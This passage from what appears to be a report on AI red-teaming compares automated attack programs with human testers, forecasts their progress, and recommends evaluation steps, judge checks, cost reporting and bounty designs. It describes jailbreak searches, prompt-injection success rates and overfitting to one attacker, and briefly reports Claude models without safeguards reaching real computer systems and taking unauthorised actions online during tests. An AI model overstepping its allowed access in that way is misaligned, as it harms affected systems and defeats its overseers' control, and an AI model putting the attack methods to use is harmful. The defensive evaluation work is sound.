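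Anthropic also graded the result. The original goal was to focus on chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic reported covers only biological ones.

One success should change a sceptic's mind only moderately. Suppose she thinks developers are equally likely to be well calibrated, meeting 60% of the goals in which they have moderate confidence, or too optimistic, meeting 30%. One success raises her probability that they are well calibrated from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's targets also weren't all easy. The same archive shows that it moved one security project's deadline from May to September and retired an alignment goal after doing less red-teaming of its alignment arguments than it had intended.

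In 2025, Anthropic wrote on its red-team blog that in security competitions its AI "lagged behind the best human teams at the toughest challenges". The crowd in that year's AgentDojo contest also broke nine scenarios that an automated search had missed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published four main comparisons of their attack programs with people, one for GPT-Red and three for Anvil, and the programs won all four. Programs took the lead within about a year, but the programs and tasks had changed too much to measure a rate of progress.

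A simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases is to add one to the successes and two to the cases, then divide. Four wins in four comparisons give a 5/6, or 83%, chance of a win in the next one. Selective publication makes this record weaker evidence of ability, but it also makes the next published comparison more likely to show a win, as does the programs' continuing improvement.

Research on AI safety offers a hint about the value of human ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. For comparison, 28 experienced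 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods outperformed the researchers' methods, and giving the agents human ideas as a starting direction didn't improve their results.

If the same is true of red-teaming, developers can't count on people to stay valuable by suggesting where the program should begin. But the result may not carry over completely. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment had no fresh human ideas, but they could still read published research. In *Claudini*, agents did far worse when they lost their library of published methods. Every failure in Chen and colleagues' experiment also had a benchmark, whereas a new strategy, by definition, has no test yet. The result applies most directly to tasks with a known goal, where programs already lead.

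### Forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's own judgement. "The three companies" are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The forecasts about comparisons apply only if someone publishes at least one that qualifies.

| Task | Forecast | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known goals on familiar systems | In most new head-to-head tests with a goal fixed in advance, the program breaks more scenarios than the people do | 31 December 2027 | 92% |
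| Known goals on familiar systems | In at least one new public contest with 300 or more entrants, people break every model at least once | 31 December 2027 | 90% |
| New strategies | The next comparison that sorts attacks by strategy, as Anthropic's did, includes at least one that only people used | 31 December 2027 | 88% |
| New strategies | In at least one such comparison, the program uses 90% or more of the strategies that people used | 31 December 2028 | 50% |
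| New kinds of product | One of the three companies reports a serious weakness in a new kind of product that people found and its automated attacker had missed | 31 December 2027 | 80% |
| Deciding what counts as harm | One of the three companies states that a model sets its categories of forbidden content without human approval | 31 December 2028 | 4% |
| Deciding what counts as harm | One of the three companies reports that a model makes the final ruling on severity for most bounty submissions, with no human review | 31 December 2028 | 35% |

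The two forecasts about known goals are compatible. Programs will probably break more scenarios than people, but a crowd that makes hundreds of thousands of attempts will probably still break every model at least once. The capability gap implies that people's success rates will fall, but they could fall for years before reaching zero. A large contest that ended with several models unbroken would make the case for a rapid decline much stronger.

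People will probably use some strategies in the next comparison that Anvil doesn't. The forecast requires only one, and the last comparison had 18. Chance alone would produce a few, since researchers work from samples of each side's attacks. Reaching 90% coverage is a much harder test for Anvil, which used 30 of people's 48 strategies (63%) and would have needed 44. Anthropic could close much of that gap by giving Anvil the missing strategies as starting points, which would count for this forecast but tell us little about whether Anvil can invent strategies itself. A stronger base model might also close the gap without that help. But new participants and new defences will keep leading to strategies that Anvil hasn't seen, so the outcome could easily go either way.

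People also have a practical advantage on new kinds of product, because they can start using one on its first day, while automated attackers need someone to build a test environment for it first. GPT-Red needed a simulated copy of Vendy before it attacked the real vending machine, and Anvil needs tasks, tools and a judge. OpenAI has said that people find attacks that GPT-Red misses, so the forecast requires only that one of the three companies reports a specific and serious case. The main risk to the forecast is that the companies find such cases and keep them private. People's advantage should shrink as agents get better at building their own test environments, and for any single product it may last only weeks.

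The last two forecasts treat applying the rules separately from making them. Models already do most of the routine judging in red-teaming, and a company that receives thousands of bounty submissions has good reason to let a model make the final ruling, especially if people can appeal. But deciding what to forbid means deciding whose interests count and by how much, which a greater ability to find attacks doesn't settle. For example, a biology classifier that blocks more questions will stop more misuse but also more legitimate research. Companies will also remain answerable to courts, regulators and customers for what they choose to forbid. A model may well draft the categories of forbidden content by 2028, but a company that let it adopt them without approval would save only a little time and would find the decision very hard to defend after an accident.

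## What follows for evaluation pipelines

On present evidence, a developer testing a model before release should automate most of the attacks and reserve human red-teamers for tasks where programs are weak or have no clear goal to work toward. The table lists the steps of such a pipeline in order.

| Step | Who should lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm and the threat | People | It is a choice about what to forbid, which no judge can score |
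| Attack at a stated budget | An adaptive program | It breaks more known targets, and the developer can rerun it on every version |
| Probe where the program is weak | People, using programs | They still use strategies that programs miss |
| Judge the results | A model, with people checking samples | There are too many results to read, but models make systematic mistakes |
| Patch | Engineers, with a program supplying examples | Someone has to choose between a quick fix and a redesign |
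| Retest on held-back attacks | A program, plus outside testers | The attacks used for patching can't show whether the patch works on others |

### Defining the harm and the threat

The developer has to specify what the model must not do, who might try to make it do that, what those attackers can control and how much they can spend. For the bookshop, a customer who types to the assistant and a stranger who posts a review are different threats, and testing for one reveals little about the other.

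Models can draft the forbidden requests used to test safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, used a model this way for a public ranking of models' safeguards launched in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a jailbroken DeepSeek model wrote 15 candidate requests for each of 30 topics in weapons and cybersecurity. The team chose six per topic and had two specialists rate each one. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has legitimate industrial uses. A better model could have drafted clearer requests, but someone would still have had to decide how much legitimate use to block.

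### Attacking at a stated budget

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years of work for a single chip. The figure is most useful alongside the number of attempts and the information the attacker received, because other testers can't easily convert GPU hours into either.

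A developer can try a cheap sweep of fixed attacks before paying for an adaptive search. FAR.AI's toolkit has 67 building blocks, adapted mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations in three rounds, each with more requests than the last. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any of five subject areas. An experienced red-teamer also assembled 500 combinations from the same blocks.

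| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Human judgement helped a lot, but the comparison was only with random choice, and an adaptive program would also learn which blocks work. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert sharpened attacks on the same weak points and didn't uncover different kinds of weakness. But the expert had to use the same blocks as the random search, so the test gave them almost no chance to find a new kind.

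A model that fails this sweep needs basic repairs before anyone pays for a more expensive test, but one that passes may still be easy to break with adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI deliberately left out. Its fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak against Claude Opus 4.8, while the adaptive search in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* broke that model on 11.5% of harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is harder to achieve than breaking a single request, but a developer would want to know about both.

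### Where to send people

Human red-teamers are most useful where the attack program does badly. GPT-Red does badly with long conversations and images, and any program does badly with a product that nobody has yet built a test environment for. Cisco (2026) suggests sending a model for manual review if its attack success rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between test regimes, and publishing success rates for each family of strategies with every release. Both would help direct people to known weaknesses, though neither can flag a strategy that is missing from the tests.

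The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute have used both people and programs to test Anthropic's classifiers. Their red-teamers saw the classifiers' scores in real time and had details of the safeguards' design and a record of known weaknesses. Anthropic reports that it restructured its safeguards after the red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak, because blocking that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

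The institutes also built an automated system that improved a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person found the original. Either way, the result suggests that developers should keep weak attacks and have a program try to improve them. Some of the 18 strategies that only people used against Anthropic's biology classifiers may need no more than this kind of improvement. People will rarely submit partly working attacks to a bounty that pays only for finished jailbreaks.

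### Judging the results

Programs produce too many results for people to read, so a model has to do most of the judging. Two recent projects compared their model judges' verdicts with people's. Timm and colleagues had red-teamers label 600 responses, and Yuan and colleagues had five people vote on 200 results from AgenticRed.

| | FAR.AI's judge | AgenticRed's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 89.0% | 88.5% |
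| Real successes it missed | 23.6% | 6.8% |
| Failures it counted as successes | 2.3% | 25.0% |

The two judges agreed with people almost equally often but made opposite mistakes. FAR.AI's judge will tend to make a model look safer than it is, and AgenticRed's an attacker look stronger than it is. Readers can't see this difference if a developer publishes only the agreement rate.

The error rates of FAR.AI's judge could matter a lot near the 75% threshold. If they applied equally to every response, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed about a third of real successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The errors can't be that uniform, because the test recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Strong jailbreaks probably draw clearer answers, which are easier to recognise. But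 the judge's errors could still partly explain Grok 4.5's score of zero in biology.

People need to check a random sample of the attacks that the automated judge marked as failures, as well as those it marked as successes. If they read 300 marked failures and find no missed jailbreak, the developer can be 95% confident that the judge is wrong about fewer than 1% of all marked failures. A run of a million attempts could still contain nearly 10,000 missed jailbreaks, so a developer worried about rare, severe ones would need a larger sample or one that concentrates on attempts with borderline scores.

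Human judges also need training. FAR.AI's five labellers practised on ten shared examples, discussed their disagreements and refined their instructions. Their agreement then reached 0.80 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, much higher than the poor to fair agreement in Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study.

A successful attack also needs a severity rating. For cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that adds up scores for how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could obtain it. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw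 in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have rated higher then. It would now rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A model can apply most of the scale, but specialists should check the most severe ratings because they know best what attackers can already do.

### Patching and retesting

Programs are good at generating the example attacks needed for a patch. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find and patch weaknesses in the company's browser agent. An engineer still has to decide whether more examples will fix the problem or the system needs a new design, as Anthropic's did after the government testers jailbroke it.

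A patch may also work only on the attacks used to make it. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, guarded against a simple form of this when they gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to repair an open model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, while another 337 stayed hidden until it had committed to a fix. But both sets came from the same two benchmarks, so the hidden questions could show whether the fix worked on new questions, but not whether it worked on new kinds of attack.

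A stricter test would hold back whole strategies from training. If Anthropic trained a classifier on 44 of the 54 strategies in its biology comparison, it could use the other ten to check whether the improvement extends to attacks of a different kind. It would need new strategies for the next round, because engineers who see the results will start to design around the old ones.

#### What GPT-5.6 Sol's two failure rates measure

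Two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol appear to show overfitting to a single attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI, which trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed, which sounds as though a better attacker got past defences tuned to GPT-Red.

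TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect injections, which reach the model through tools, files or web pages. OpenAI defines a direct injection as a user's own attempt to override instructions that should take priority. The two figures therefore cover attacks that arrive by different routes, which probably explains the gap between them. GPT-Red probably made both sets of attacks.

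The gap still matters to anyone who uses Sol as an agent. If every attempt were independent, 100 direct attempts would have a 5% chance of at least one success, compared with 98% for 100 indirect ones. These figures are rough because scenarios differ in difficulty, but a company that quoted only the 0.05% success rate for direct attempts would still mislead customers about the risk from a malicious web page.

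Overfitting remains possible, since OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Sol and to test it. A related problem may be visible in the results for Fake Chain-of-Thought, whose success rate on Sol OpenAI reports only as below 10%. If the true rate were 5%, these attacks would work 100 times as often as GPT-Red's direct injections do on average, so they could make up at most 1% of those injections. An attacker that learns against improving defenders may abandon an old strategy once its success rate falls, and then nobody checks whether it still works occasionally. Replaying an archive of old attacks would test this and take little compute.

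#### Using Anvil to measure a defence

Anthropic's work on the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning shows that an archive can't replace an adaptive test. 智东西 reports how successive versions did on three checks.

| Check | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed to break half its sessions, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
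| Requests Anvil needed to break half its sessions, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The classifiers improved almost 80-fold on fixed attacks but only three- to fourfold against Anvil. In real traffic on Opus 5, the success rate fell by a little more than half. These figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer that looked only at fixed attacks would probably have greatly overestimated its progress.

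The real-traffic figures are unusually valuable because few developers publish checks of whether their tests predict what happens to customers. All three measures improved together, which is some evidence that Anvil's results hold outside the laboratory. Anthropic cautions that it made other improvements during the same period, so it can't attribute the whole fall in real attacks to Anvil. The people attacking its models may also have changed. Anthropic could separate these effects by briefly giving a new classifier to a random half of its traffic and comparing the two halves.

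Anthropic also built a faster version of the test, with 79 sessions that each pair a task with a strategy that worked before. This cuts an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranks the classifiers in the same order. It works well for engineers who want to compare several versions in a day. But it uses only known strategies, so a classifier could do well on it and still be vulnerable to a new one. Anthropic would still need to run a full search before release.

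### Blind spots within one family of models

A mistake that a company's models share can pass through every stage of the pipeline. If Claude fails to recognize that some information is dangerous, a classifier trained on Claude's examples may let it through, an attacker built on Claude may not try to elicit it, and a judge built on Claude may rate an answer containing it as harmless.

The evidence for such blind spots is mostly indirect. Anvil missed strategies that people used, but differences in instructions or sampling could also explain that. The potential effect of blind spots is easier to calculate. If two attackers each miss 20% of a model's flaws and their misses are independent, only 4% of the flaws escape both. If half of each attacker's misses are flaws that neither could ever find, and the rest are independent, about 11% escape both, and running either attacker for longer won't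 help much.

A developer should therefore run at least one attacking model from another company and count the flaws that only it finds. That model may still miss the same flaws as the developer's own, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text. People outside the company are a better check if they bring knowledge that isn't in that text.

Outside testers often have worse tools, though. Safeguards block most attacks by an ordinary Claude account, and Timm and colleagues used open models to rate how harmful requests were because closed models frequently refused to do even that. An outsider limited to weaker attackers may report that a model is safe when the developer's own program would break it in an hour.

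Some outsiders get better access. The government institutes received versions of Claude without safeguards, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the security company tested the model without the public product's cybersecurity protections. But this access carries risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems, after an error in an outside evaluator's test environment let them reach the internet. In a fourth incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

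As a compromise, a developer could run the unguarded attacker in its own secure environment and let evaluators direct it remotely. But the developer could then watch what they tried and might fix those particular weaknesses just before the official test. A government institute with good containment could host the attacker instead. This would protect the evaluators' independence, but it would mean trusting one more organisation with a dangerous model.

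### Reporting what an attack costs

FAR.AI ranks models by the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak with its toolkit, which is $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cybersecurity alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts Grok's cost at $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that an attacker would probably need more than $14,000 to find one.

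The price of breaking a safeguard shows which attackers it is likely to stop, whereas a success rate can do so only when reported with a budget. Hours of attacker effort can be used in the same way. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK institute broke every system it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. A success rate would have been 100% at both dates, hiding the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues likewise used more than 1,700 hours of testing to compare versions of Anthropic's classifiers by how often human red-teamers found a weakness and by the shortest time anyone needed to find one.

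FAR.AI's prices cover only fixed attacks chosen at random by an attacker who already has its toolkit. The expert needed an average of 1.3 combinations per universal jailbreak on Grok, compared with about 16 for the random search, so a skilled attacker would pay much less for computing. The $14,000 is also a statistical lower bound, based on a search that failed. Searching for twice as long without success would raise it, even though the model would be no safer.

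An average or a median can also hide the attack that matters most. Anthropic reports how many requests Anvil needs to break half its sessions, which is a stable number for comparing classifiers. But a criminal may need only one success, and Anvil's first substantial leak in the comparison with human experts took 435 requests. A developer could publish both figures by plotting the share of sessions broken against the number of requests, with the judge's error rates beside the graph.

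### Paying bounty hunters for new strategies

If programs can find most variations on a known attack, a bounty should stop paying people much for finding them. If a contest pays $100 for each scenario an entrant breaks, most sensible entrants will copy a template rather than invent a strategy, because a template that works on 40 scenarios earns $4,000, while a new strategy that works on two earns $200.

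The organisers could instead pay $2,000 for the first demonstration of a strategy and $10 for each further scenario it breaks. The copier then earns $400 and the inventor earns $2,010. The small payments still reward people for showing how widely a strategy works, although a program could test that more cheaply.

The hard part is deciding which submissions are new. Anthropic's draft severity scale would be a poor guide, because it gives full marks for discoverability to techniques that are already public and none to one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential. That makes sense for measuring danger, but a bounty that followed it would pay extra for known techniques. A better test is to try each submission on a copy of the system patched against every known strategy. If the attack still works, it probably exploits something the patches don't cover. A weak patch would let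 old strategies pass as new ones, so a person should also read the submission, and entrants should be able to appeal.

A developer could run its own attack program first, then pay people only for the attacks it missed. This would measure exactly what people add. But unless entrants could see a list of the strategies the program had already found, they would waste many hours on them, and a public list would help criminals. The scheme would work better with a small group of vetted testers who could see the list and were paid at least partly by the hour, so that they don't bear all the risk of finding nothing.

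Open bounties would still be useful, because a developer can't vet people it hasn't heard of. Anthropic says that bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide pool of talent, while specialist teams find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to spot. A bounty can therefore also help a developer recruit. For example, the four entrants in the 2026 prompt injection contest who each wrote a template that worked widely would be obvious people to hire.

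### Whether independent human testing is worth the money

The objection to keeping human testers is that each of their findings costs more every year and machine search might have found it anyway, so a developer should spend the money on more machine search.

A human test would cost a large developer relatively little. Anthropic's biology bounty took 430 hours, and paying for all of them at an assumed $150 an hour would cost about $65,000. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 each, so the human test would add about 6% to that. If it had a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw that the program had missed, it would pay for itself whenever finding the flaw early saved at least $1.3 million, which is far less than the harm a biological weapon would cause.

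A company like the bookshop would get much less for its money, because revealing an ending does little damage. It would do better to choose a model whose developer publishes good test results, run a cheap set of fixed attacks on its own assistant, and ask a few employees to read some conversations.

Independent testers also check the developer's claims. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that Anthropic presented no independent validation of its comparison. Outsiders can be useful here even if they find no more flaws than Anvil does. If they quickly find a severe weakness in a system that Anvil rates as strong, they have shown that the developer's measure is unreliable.

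Time is a harder problem than money, because human red-teamers may need weeks and a developer may have only days before a release. But human testing can start earlier and continue after the release. The government institutes worked on prototypes of Anthropic's safeguards before launch and continued afterward. OpenAI says it reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks that people report once a model is in use, so a finding that comes too late for the release can still protect users.

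A developer also needs a way to decide when human testing has stopped being useful. One or two rounds without a discovery are weak evidence that it has. If each round has a 20% chance of finding something new, five in a row will find nothing about a third of the time. To learn more from an empty round, the developer could leave a known weakness unpatched in a test copy of the system without telling the testers. If they find it and nothing else, the defences are probably good. If they miss it, the round is better evidence of the testers' limits than of the model's security.
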